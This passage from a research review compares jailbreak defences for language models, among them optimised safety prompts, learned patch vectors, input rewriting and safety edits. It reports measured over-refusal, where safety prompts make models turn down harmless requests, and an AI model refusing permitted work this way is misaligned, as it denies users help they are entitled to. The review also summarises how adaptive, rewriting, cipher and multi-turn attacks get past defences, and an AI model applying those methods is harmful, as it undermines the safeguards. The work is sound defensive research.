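| GPT-4 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 13% |

The protection carries over to new attacks, but only slightly on the two closed models. The novelty of the attacks does not fully explain this, because GPT-4 also gained little protection against the rewriting attack, which the search had used. That attack's success rate fell only from 34% to 31% on HarmBench, compared with a drop from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench. HarmBench includes kinds of request that were missing from the search, such as copyright infringement, and the two benchmarks use different judges. A new category of harm may therefore weaken an optimised prompt as much as a new attack does.

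Zhou and colleagues also give a theorem about how far the protection extends to unseen requests and attacks. The printed formula adds a term for stronger attackers, which implies more protection against stronger attacks, but the surrounding text describes a loss. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how far the protection extends.

### A term for harmless requests

Robust Prompt Optimization optimises its suffix only for refusal, but the suffix reduced performance on ordinary tasks only modestly. It lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.6 points on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers in short conversations out of 10, and hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some answers mentioned the suffix, mainly when the question was short, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding it only to longer messages. They report no unnecessary refusals, but neither test contains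 harmless questions that sound harmful.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, put harmless requests into the objective. Their safety prompt is a prefix of 15 tokens before the user's message. Let q be a harmless question and b its normal answer. The prefix s has to minimise

α × [−log P_W(b | s, q)] + (1 − α) × [−log P_W(r | s, A(x))]

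The first part penalises a prefix that makes the normal answer less likely, and the second penalises one that makes the refusal less likely. A weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. When Mo and colleagues lowered α, fewer attacks succeeded, but the model's MMLU score also fell.

The attack in this search is a string of 20 tokens. In each of 100 rounds, the program first changes the string to make harmful answers more likely despite the current prefix, then changes the prefix to reduce the combined loss. The harmful requests are again 25 from AdvBench, and the harmless ones come from a set of 100 questions that people typed into Bing.

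The prefix cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna with 7 billion parameters and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2. The search had used only one of the five attacks, and three of the others were of a different class. In the same comparison, Self-Reminder did not change Vicuna's rate at all under any attack. Two earlier studies had found that it had some effect on Vicuna, so this baseline result calls for some caution.

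The prefixes also worked on other models. One found on Llama 3 reduced the success rate of optimised strings on Vicuna from 92% to 2%. Another, from a joint search on two sizes of Vicuna, reduced the success rate of the rewriting attack from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. Mo and colleagues also tried this prefix on requests in Bengali, where the success rate fell from 13% to 0% on GPT-3.5 and from 9% to 1% on GPT-4. They suspect that a garbled prefix depends less on English than a written instruction does. The Bengali results give only weak support for this, because they cover one language and the success rates were already low without the prefix.

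These results look much better than the HarmBench results for Robust Prompt Optimization, but the main tests used requests from AdvBench, as did the search for the prompt. These tests vary the attack and the model far more than the kind of request.

It is also unclear how much the harmless term achieves. MT-Bench scores rose slightly on Vicuna and Llama 2 when each used a prefix fitted to it. With Vicuna's prefix, scores fell by 0.33 points on GPT-3.5 and 0.55 on GPT-4, whereas the suffix from Zhou and colleagues lowered the GPT-4 score by only 0.12. The term may mainly preserve the performance of the model used in the search. It also uses ordinary search-engine questions, so it does not specifically protect harmless questions that sound suspicious, such as how to check whether a painting was stolen. Mo and colleagues do not report how often models refuse such questions.

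### Learned vectors in place of words

A text prompt can use only the vectors in the model's vocabulary, one for each token. Before the first layer, a program can also insert vectors that correspond to no token. Their values can change by any small amount, so gradient descent can train them directly, without a shortlist of token swaps. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) groups optimised strings and learned vectors as one family of defences, and notes that earlier learned vectors are static, so the same ones precede every message.

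Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, propose that developers distribute such vectors as safety patches between major releases. They imagine a developer that has released a model M with a known fault and has a safer version M′ that is not yet ready. The patch V is a set of 50 vectors placed before the user's message. Training aims to make the patched model's next-token probabilities match those of the safer model:

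V* = the V that minimises the average of KL( P_M′(· | x) ‖ P_M(· | V, x) ) over the prompts x

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The weights of both models stay fixed. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, the patch contains 204,800 trained numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

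The training approximates this objective in two stages. The vectors start as copies of those for a short written instruction to generate safe responses. The first stage trains them to reproduce the safer model's answers. The second uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and raises the probability of the safer model's answer relative to the original model's. The first stage alone left toxicity close to its original level, and the second alone made the text much less fluent.

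In the toxicity tests, the models continued a piece of text five times, and a prompt counted as a failure if any continuation was toxic. Arif and colleagues trained the patches on one collection, RealToxicityPrompts, and tested them on unused prompts from it and on prompts from another collection, AttaQ. The failure rates were:

| Model | Same collection: original | Same collection: patched | Same collection: safer model | New collection: original | New collection: patched | New collection: safer model |
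|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 92.5% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 85.8% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 58.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 88.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 70.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The patches worked on unfamiliar prompts and often did better than the safer models they imitated. But all nine figures for the new collection are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test used as few as 24 prompts. With so few prompts, a true failure rate of about 12% could still produce a result of zero. The patched models also wrote less fluently than the safer ones. On the new collection, the perplexity of their text was 10.0 to 10.6, compared with 6.8 to 7.3 for the safer models and 6.5 to 7.0 for the original models.

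For harmful requests, Arif and colleagues fine-tuned two copies each of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3, one on harmless instructions, which left it too compliant, and the other on refusals. The patch reduced the attack success rate on 320 HarmBench requests from 68–70% to zero on all three models. A short written safety prompt reduced it only to 28–57%.

The study has no test for false refusals, which makes a rate of zero less impressive. Perplexity cannot reveal them, because the researchers measured it on the model's own answers and a refusal is fluent text. The results table also lists the same perplexity, to four decimal places, for the patched and the safer model in each of the three pairs, which is unlikely when models sample their answers at random.

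Other results in the study suggest that a patch can affect more than the behaviour it was trained to change. On Llama 2, a patch trained only against gender bias cut the average maximum toxicity score from 0.78 to 0.05, as much as one trained against toxicity. In two printed examples, Vicuna with the bias patch gave almost the same description of a friend who likes grey and a friend who collects things. Such patches may work partly by steering the model towards bland stock text, whatever the prompt.

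A learned patch shares some properties with a safety prompt and others with a weight edit. Like a prompt, it takes up space in the input, adds a little computation to every query and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the operator can remove it at once or use different patches for different customers. But it consists of trained numbers that nobody can read, as an edit does, and building it requires access to the model's internals. An operator also cannot send it through a text-only interface. The strings from Zhou, Mo and their colleagues can move between models because they are ordinary text, but a patch depends on how its model represents tokens. Arif and colleagues do not test a patch on any model other than its own.

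### Rewriting the user's message by rule

AlcaTRAz, the September 2026 defence that inserts punctuation, is based on the idea that many attack prompts depend on their exact form, while a harmless question still makes sense with some stray brackets in it.

Each AlcaTRAz rule selects positions at fixed fractions of the message's length and inserts characters before, after or around the token there, up to 60% of the message's length. Reš and colleagues found their rule by genetic programming, a search modelled on evolution. The search starts with 50 random rules and runs for 105 generations, scoring each rule and combining and altering the better ones to form the next generation. The score depends on how far the model complies with harmful requests, with a small penalty for length. Computing it requires only the model's answers, not its gradients. As in Robust Prompt Optimization, the objective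 has no term for harmless requests.

The training set contained only ten cybersecurity requests, each in its plain form and inside 22 attacks. The test used 1,120 other requests from 24 categories, with the same 22 attacks, on 33 models. On the 0-to-10 compliance scale, the share of answers that scored 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, and the share that scored 2 or less rose from 6.1% to 50.1%. The average score for answers to 1,120 harmless questions from Quora fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. With goal prioritisation, which had done well in 2023, 54.8% of answers to harmful requests in this test scored 8 or more, and the average score for harmless questions fell to 5.70.

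This is broad evidence of transfer to new requests and models. It is not evidence of transfer to new attacks, because the search had already used all 22 attacks. The effect also varied by attack. The median score fell from 9 to 2 for one attack that hides the request in a cipher, but only from 10 to 8 for one based on optimised strings.

Reš and colleagues did not compare their rule with random punctuation of the same length, so it is unclear whether the search itself was worthwhile. Altering the text can also make a model less safe. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found that a defence based on random character changes raised the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Reš and colleagues also saw rare cases where a model refused the original message but answered the altered one.

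### Attackers who know about the defence

All the attack success rates so far come from attackers who do not know that a defence is in place, the weakest of the three types of attacker that Reš and colleagues distinguish.

An attacker who knows that a defence exists, but not its details, can vary the message and try again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, found that ten attempts instead of one raised attack success by 8 to 40 points on two open models, with or without hand-written safety prompts. A low success rate for single attempts is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a persistent user, even one who doesn't know what the prompt contains.

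The most capable attacker knows the defence's exact text or rule and can prepare an attack against it. Zhou and colleagues tested their suffix against such an attacker and found little change. The rewriting attack succeeded 20% of the time on Vicuna, up from 16%, and no attack succeeded on Llama 2. Mo and colleagues saw a larger effect on the defended Vicuna, where attacks that had succeeded 1% to 5% of the time succeeded 18% to 37% of the time once the attacker knew the prefix. This was still well below the 55% to 92% without a defence.

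Stronger attacks later overturned the more favourable of these results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to Robust Prompt Optimization and reached success rates of 96% and 98%. The min-max objective only prepares the prompt for the worst attack that the program could find with its own methods and computing budget. The prompt then stays the same, so a real attacker can search for longer and use methods that the program never tried.

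Mo and colleagues argue that protection against an attacker with full knowledge is an ideal rather than a practical goal, because a developer can keep the model's weights and the defence secret. This is reasonable for a hosted chatbot if the prefix does not leak, but it does not apply to an open model with a published prefix. A leak could also do more harm because these prefixes transfer easily between models, so one prefix may be protecting many of them.

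The searches described here all scored replies to single messages, so they did not optimise defences against attackers who spread a request over several turns. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, such attackers succeeded in 42.1% of conversations on average across six open models, even with a monitor reading the whole exchange.

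## How safety prompts shift the decision to refuse

A safety prompt could reduce harmful answers by helping the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more requests of both kinds.

### Discriminability and the refusal threshold

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory as a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For refusals, each request gives the language model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses if that amount is above its threshold. The theory assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for harmless requests and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for harmful ones.

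Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The refusal threshold (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Neither is directly visible, but two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Under the theory's assumptions,

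H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Writing z for the inverse of Φ and solving the two equations gives

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without a safety prompt refuses 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, d′ is 1.81 and c is 0.38. Two different safety prompts might then have these effects:

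| Condition | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Prompt A | 0.85 | 0.22 | 1.81 | −0.13 |
| Prompt B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

Both prompts stop the same number of harmful answers. Prompt A does so only by lowering the threshold for refusal, which adds 12 false refusals per hundred harmless requests, while prompt B makes the model's refusals more accurate. Subtracting FA from H would be misleading here, because the difference grows from 60 to 63 points under prompt A even though discriminability has not changed.

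In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, the claude.ai prompt looks more like prompt A, if every answer that isn't harmful counts as a refusal. For Claude Opus 5, the prompt changed d′ only from 4.9 to 4.8 but lowered c from 0.67 to 0.21. For Claude Sonnet 5, d′ went from 4.4 to 4.6 and c from 0.34 to −0.12. These estimates are rough because, at such low error rates, they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves.

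### Thirteen models under 72 system prompts

The most direct test so far comes from November 2026. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with one priority:

- answer directly when it is safe to do so
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask a clarifying question when the user's intent is unclear
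- answer only when the evidence is sufficient
- follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones
- treat quoted or retrieved text as information, not as instructions
- offer safe help in place of harmful help
- classify or summarise harmful text without acting on it.

Each family came at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only names the priority, an explicit one also says when it applies, and an explicit prompt with a fallback adds what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts in total. Ten open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Three commercial models answered a much smaller set. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters classified the answers without seeing the request or the system prompt.

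Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each factor's influence with partial η², which compares the variation the factor explains with the variation no factor explains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

More detailed instructions made the models readier to refuse, but did not reliably make their refusals more accurate. As prompts went from vague to explicit to explicit with a fallback, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, where a lower value means a model refuses more readily. Average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and the effect of clarity on it was not statistically significant. Among the prompt families, c was highest under prompts to answer (0.55) and lowest under prompts to refuse (0.30), and all 13 models were readier to refuse when prompted to do so.

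The practical difference between those two families is modest. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is close to the average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The choice of model matters much more. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

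Prompt families had a small but surprising effect on discriminability. Prompts to answer directly had the highest d′, at 2.46, while prompts to check the evidence or clarify the user's intent had 2.25 and 2.28. The scoring may explain part of this. The analysis counts only outright refusals as hits, so responding to a harmful request with a question or a safe alternative counts as a miss. A prompt that encourages such responses can lower the measured d′ even if the model handles the request well.

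### Clarifying questions and safe help

Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore also sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types. For this they added 2,520 test items from IHEval, a benchmark in which instructions from different sources may conflict. Six of the families aim at one of the response types, and each made its own type more common:

| Response type | Share under the matching family | Share under the other families |
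|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Clarifying question | 47.4% | 32.3% |
| Refusal | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Following the higher-ranking instruction | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| Safe help | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Treating quoted text as information | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The increase in clarifying questions is the largest in percentage points and also one of the more credible. When a person labelled 105 responses, the automated judge's label matched on 14 of the 15 that the person called clarification. It matched on only 5 of the 27 that the person called safe help, and most of the others were classed as direct answers. Prompts probably increase safe help, but the table's percentages for it are unreliable.

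The evidence on the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is limited. Because of the cost, the threshold analysis used only 28 to 30 XSTest requests for each. The subset common to all 13 models had eight harmful requests, so the response to a single request can change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The main finding does not depend on these three models. For the ten open models alone, the effect of prompt family was 0.063 on d′ and 0.360 on c, and the effect of clarity was 0.002 on d′ and 0.260 on c.

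More importantly, the statistical analysis compares prompts only with each other and leaves out the condition without a system prompt. It shows that rewording a prompt mainly moves the refusal threshold, but it does not directly test whether adding one does the same. Each prompt also set a single priority, whereas deployed prompts combine many, and none of the requests included an attack prompt.

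### Text that has nothing to do with safety

The threshold is also easy to move by accident. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They ran some models both with and without a reasoning mode, for 22 settings in total, and sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. Attaching a plain white image clearly changed c in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. In the 14 settings where refusals clearly changed for both harmful and harmless requests, the two always changed in the same direction.

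Their control condition, which replaced the image with a long passage of neutral filler text before the request, matters more for safety prompts. The filler lowered c by 0.87 on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and raised it by 0.73 on MiMo-VL-7B. Both changes are larger than the average difference of 0.25 between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer in the November study, though the sizes aren't directly comparable because the filler was far longer than most safety prompts. Still, a before-and-after test cannot show that a safety prompt worked because of its instructions unless it also tries neutral text of the same length.

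### Harm that the model has to work out

A February 2026 study by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, appears to conflict with the finding that prompts mainly move the threshold. They studied attacks that spread a harmful request across a long text, so that the model has to infer the aim before it can refuse. They then added a system prompt asking the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. They measured false refusals with 100 harmless but sensitive queries at three text lengths.

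| Model | Harmful answers, no safety prompt | Harmful answers, safety prompt | False refusals, no safety prompt | False refusals, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 32% | 3% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 24% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 1% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

The prompt greatly reduced harmful answers from all three models. False refusals rose for two of them and fell for GPT-4.1, but by only about five responses out of 300, which could be due to chance.

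These figures suggest that discriminability (d′) rose for all three models, since a lower threshold for refusing cannot explain them alone. If GPT-4.1's d′ had not changed, reducing harmful answers to 24% would have raised false refusals to about 39%. The same calculation predicts about 40% for GPT-oss-20b and 33% for GPT-5.2, roughly three times what Fu and colleagues observed.

However, the two measures are not quite parallel. An answer counted as harmful only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 5, and as a false refusal only if the judge gave it a 1, meaning a complete refusal. A prompt that made fully harmful answers only partly harmful would therefore appear to improve discriminability. This may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

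The results are compatible with those of Gupta and Tanwisuth, who found that prompts affect the threshold more than discriminability but did not rule out that prompts can improve discriminability. Their harmful requests were explicit, so a model could recognise the harm without being told to look for it. In the long texts, the instruction leads the model to make a check that it often skips. When Fu and colleagues tested harmless requests scattered in the same way, three models pieced the aim together 95% to 100% of the time, so comprehension was not the main obstacle. On the harmful versions, the share of GPT-oss-20b's responses that failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% with low reasoning effort to 13.0% with high effort. A safety prompt is likely to improve discriminability when it leads the model to find evidence of harm that it would otherwise have missed.

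### False refusals in practice

The original tests of Self-Reminder and Robust Prompt Optimization left out harmless questions that sound harmful. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports results that include them. On science, mathematics and programming questions, both defences kept false refusals below 1% on average. On XSTest, where the undefended model already refused 12.2% of the harmless questions, Self-Reminder added 8.3 percentage points and Robust Prompt Optimization added 16.1. The optimised prompt added about twice as many false refusals as the hand-written one, as one might expect from a search that rewards only refusal. These tests used diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many positions over several passes, so the increases may differ for conventional models.

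An instruction to refuse in doubtful cases can make models refuse many more harmless requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 36 protein-design requests to five models through commercial interfaces. A third of the requests concerned ordinary human proteins, and the rest concerned toxins or proteins from dangerous organisms. One system prompt told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, and ended "When in doubt, refuse." Compared with using no system prompt, this prompt raised the refusal rate from 0% to 86.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, from 0% to 35.6% for Mistral Large 3 and from 15.0% to 31.1% for DeepSeek R1. Nova Pro must have refused at least 60% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused all the others.

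This instruction had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a system prompt, they already refused 94.4% and 80.6% of the requests, respectively, and most of those refusals came from a filter in Anthropic's interface, outside the model. For Sonnet 4.6, a prompt presenting the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work increased refusals of the harmless requests from 42% to 62%. Wording meant to reduce refusals can therefore increase them, although this comparison used only 12 harmless requests, each sent five times.

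### What happens to the hidden states

Prompts could move the threshold by acting on a part of the model's processing that leads to refusal, without changing how the model represents harm. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in eight open chat models with 7 billion parameters. They generated 100 pairs of questions of similar length that shared a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They ran each question with no safety prompt and with each of three written safety prompts, and recorded the last input token's hidden state at the final layer. This vector holds the model's information about the question just before the answer begins.

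Zheng and colleagues made the vectors comparable by reducing each one to the two combinations of its numbers that vary most. Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most harmful questions from most harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more often, but did not noticeably widen the separation between them.

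Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question. On average across the eight models, Meta's recommended safety prompt reduced the share of harmful questions the models complied with from 37% to 5%, but raised the share of harmless questions they refused from 1% to 8%. Llama 2 did not comply with any of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, and adding one raised its false refusals from 4% to 21%. If a model already refuses nearly everything harmful in a test, lowering its threshold for refusal mainly adds false refusals.

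A later experiment by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, supports the idea that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate. Pushing a model's hidden states in the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful. Pushing them in a different direction could make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Some attack prompts weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In such cases, a safety prompt could make refusals more accurate by restoring the suppressed refusal, without improving the model's recognition of harm. The d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured describes refusals, so it cannot distinguish better recognition from a closer link between recognition and refusal.

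Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In an experiment reported in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote unsafe requests as requests on the same topics that were beyond the model's capabilities. They computed a new refusal direction from the rewritten requests and pushed the hidden states of Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, along it. On 50 harmful requests, refusals citing a lack of capability rose from 6 to 26. Different reasons for refusing thus correspond to at least partly different directions, and a direction fitted to one set of refusals may not fit another.

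### Directed Representation Optimization

If a written safety prompt moves all requests towards refusal, an obvious correction is to move only the harmful ones that way and the harmless ones back. Zheng and colleagues do this with Directed Representation Optimization, which replaces the prompt's words with learned vectors. It works as follows:

1. Collect hidden states for the 200 questions, with and without the written safety prompts. Reduce each hidden state h to a short vector g(h) of four numbers.
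2. Fit a refusal score f(h) = w · g(h) + b that predicts how often the model refuses. The vector w is the estimated refusal direction.
3. Start with the token vectors of a written safety prompt. Keep the model's weights fixed and train the prompt's vectors V to raise the score for harmful questions and lower it for harmless ones.

Let h_0 be a question's hidden state with the original prompt and h_V its hidden state with the trained vectors. With σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the refusal loss is

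L_r = −log σ( f(h_V) − f(h_0) ) for a harmful question

L_r = −log σ( f(h_0) − f(h_V) ) for a harmless question

A second loss, L_h, has the same form but uses a score fitted to predict whether the question is harmful. A third, L_U, penalises changes to the hidden state outside the four dimensions, because training could otherwise destroy information that the model needs to answer. The total loss is L_r + L_h + 0.001 × L_U.

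Starting from Meta's safety prompt, the method reduced average compliance from 9.8% to 1.6% on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions, and from 10.3% to 1.4% on 100 AdvBench requests. False refusals on new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. Together, the MaliciousInstruct and harmless results show d′ rising from about 2.8 to 4.2 while c stays close to zero, a pattern that ordinary safety prompts mostly fail to produce.

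The quality of ordinary answers also held up. With the trained vectors, the eight models won an average of 63.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 62.5% with the written prompt. Without the L_U penalty the figure dropped to 52.6%, so the penalty is needed to preserve answer quality. The trained vectors also reduced compliance under an attack with optimised strings from 13.3% to 3.1%, but the attacker had prepared those strings on Llama 2 without the defence, so this tests only an attacker unaware of it.

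The evidence is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench differ in content and form from the training questions, whereas the new harmless questions came from the same procedure as the harmless training questions. That procedure discarded any question that GPT-3.5 refused, which removed many of the borderline cases where false refusals are most likely. Because the harmless training questions share verbs with the harmful ones, they still guard against refusing suspicious-sounding questions better than the search-engine queries in Prompt Adversarial Tuning, the method of Mo and colleagues. But a question about how to check whether a painting was stolen shares more than a verb with a harmful request, and these tests do not show how the trained vectors would handle it.

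## Tuning chosen layers to give safe answers

Two methods from 2024 make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests by training the weights of a few chosen layers, whereas Directed Representation Optimization trains a prompt's vectors. The two methods differ in which layers they train. Both were tested on models released in 2023, so their success rates apply to an earlier generation of models and attacks.

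### One layer and one example

Wang and colleagues named their method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. Many earlier editing methods correct facts by starting from a name in the input, such as a person or a city, and looking for the weights linked to it. A harmful request often contains no such name, so DINM finds the layer to edit by comparing two answers.

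An edit needs one harmful request x inside one attack prompt A, an unsafe answer to it, and a safe answer r. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the input with the unsafe answer, and again on the same input with the safe answer. Record the hidden states at every layer.
2. Choose the layer where the two sets of hidden states are furthest apart: ℓ* = the ℓ that maximises ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖.
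3. Train the second matrix, W_V, of that layer's MLP block for a few steps. Keep all other weights fixed.

The distance in step 2 shows where the hidden states for the two answers differ most, which may not be where the model's answer is determined. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the lengths of the vectors and the distances between them tend to increase with depth. The rule is therefore likely to favour late layers, even if an earlier layer does more to determine the answer.

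Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = c × [−log P_W′(r | A(x), s)] + KL( P_W′(· | q, s) ‖ P_W(· | q, s) )

The first part is the safety loss from the prompt searches, except that here the weights change and the text s stays fixed. DINM appends this instruction s to every query, in training and in use. The second part preserves ordinary answers by penalising any difference between the edited and original models' next-token probabilities on a harmless question q. The number c sets the balance between the two parts.

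One example cannot determine all the weights that this training may change. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a single W_V contains about 45 million weights, and many different changes to them would make the refusal likely. The effect on other inputs depends on how closely their activations in the chosen layer resemble those of the training text.

The formula for the MLP block makes this more precise. Let m_t be the block's coefficients at token t of the training text, which training W_V leaves unchanged. With plain gradient descent, each step adjusts W_V by pairing each m_t with a correction to the block's output at that token. If G_t is the total correction for token t, a token with coefficients m in some new text receives the shift

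m ΔW = Σ (m · m_t) G_t, summed over the training tokens t

The product m · m_t is large when the new token activates the same keys as the training token. A request for help with selling a stolen bicycle would probably share many active keys with the stolen-art example, while a question about cooking would share far fewer. But every query, harmful or not, ends with DINM's instruction, so the tokens just before the answer always have something in common with the training text. This should help the edit act on harmful requests that look nothing like the example, but it should also make the edit harder to confine to harmful requests.

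### SafeEdit and its four measures

Wang and colleagues built the SafeEdit benchmark to find out how far such an edit reaches. It has nine categories of harm and 48 attack prompts. GPT-4 wrote the harmful questions and the safe answers, and an older OpenAI model wrote the unsafe ones. Each test starts from the original model, applies one edit and then checks the edited model on the input used for the edit and on four kinds of input that the edit did not use:

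- the same harmful question without an attack prompt
- the same question inside a different attack prompt
- a different question inside the same attack prompt
- a different question inside a different attack prompt.

The table gives the share of safe answers from Llama 2 and two scores for general ability. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the same defence rates for DINM. FT-L is an older editing method that fine-tunes part of the model but has no safety-specific way of choosing which part.

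| Test on Llama 2, 7 billion | Unedited | FT-L | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input used for the edit | 44.4% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Question without an attack prompt | 84.3% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| New attack prompt | 22.0% | 47.5% | 77.3% |
| New question | 46.6% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| New question and new attack prompt | 21.2% | 38.8% | 77.5% |
| Question-answering score | 55.2 | 55.4 | 53.4 |
| Summarisation score | 22.3 | 22.2 | 20.2 |

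DINM and FT-L both protect well against a new question inside the familiar attack prompt. Against new attack prompts, DINM gives about 30 points more protection than FT-L, and almost 40 points more when the question is also new. DINM's scores would be much lower in both cases if the edit had only tied a refusal to the wording of one attack.

The side effects look small by comparison. DINM lowered the question-answering score by 1.8 points and the summarisation score by 2.1 points, about 9% of its starting value. FT-L left both scores almost unchanged.

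Later work disputes these 2024 results. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that many outputs scored as safe after DINM edits were just repeated words. A high share of safe answers in the table may therefore include such text as well as refusals.

### How much the added instruction contributes

Wang and colleagues found in an ablation that removing the appended instruction reduced the share of safe answers to new questions inside new attack prompts from 77.5% to 52.2% on Llama 2.

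The unedited model gave safe answers to 21.2% of these inputs. Editing without the instruction adds 31 points, and including the instruction adds another 25. By this measure, the edit provides protection even without the instruction, although these gains do not exactly separate the two effects because an instruction can affect an edited model differently from an unedited one. Without the instruction, DINM's lead over FT-L on these inputs shrinks from 39 points to 13.

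The drop from 77.5% to 52.2% has two possible explanations. The instruction is the only text that all the queries share, so the formula for m ΔW implies that, without it, the edit has to rely on similarities between the requests and attack prompts themselves. A simpler explanation is that the instruction asks for safe behaviour, as any safety prompt does. Both effects probably occur together, and the drop doesn't show how much each contributes.

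Wang and colleagues also compared DINM directly with Self-Reminder. The average shares of safe answers on SafeEdit were:

| Model | Self-Reminder | DINM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 77.9% | 92.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 52.5% | 97.1% |

These averages come from a separate comparison, so the 92.2% differs from the 88.6% average of the five defence rates in the earlier table. Self-Reminder, the prompt-based alternative to the edit, also lowered general ability.

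DINM does better in this comparison, but it combines an edit with a different prompt from the one it is compared against. The appended instruction may account for some of the 14-point gap on Llama 2, but a difference in wording is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap on Mistral. Mistral had much less safety training than Llama 2 and, as with Vicuna in the 2023 studies, a reminder can do little if the model has not learned to refuse reliably, whereas DINM trains the model on an actual refusal.

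Both defences can also make answers worse. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, the main limitation of Self-Reminder is reduced response quality and a worse user experience, and the main limitation of DINM is a possible loss of fluency.

### Harmless instructions after the edit

Lu and colleagues argue that harmless instructions are a better test for the side effects of a safety edit than question answering or summarisation, because such instructions most resemble the inputs used for editing. In one example from their paper, a user asks how to aim better with a slingshot.

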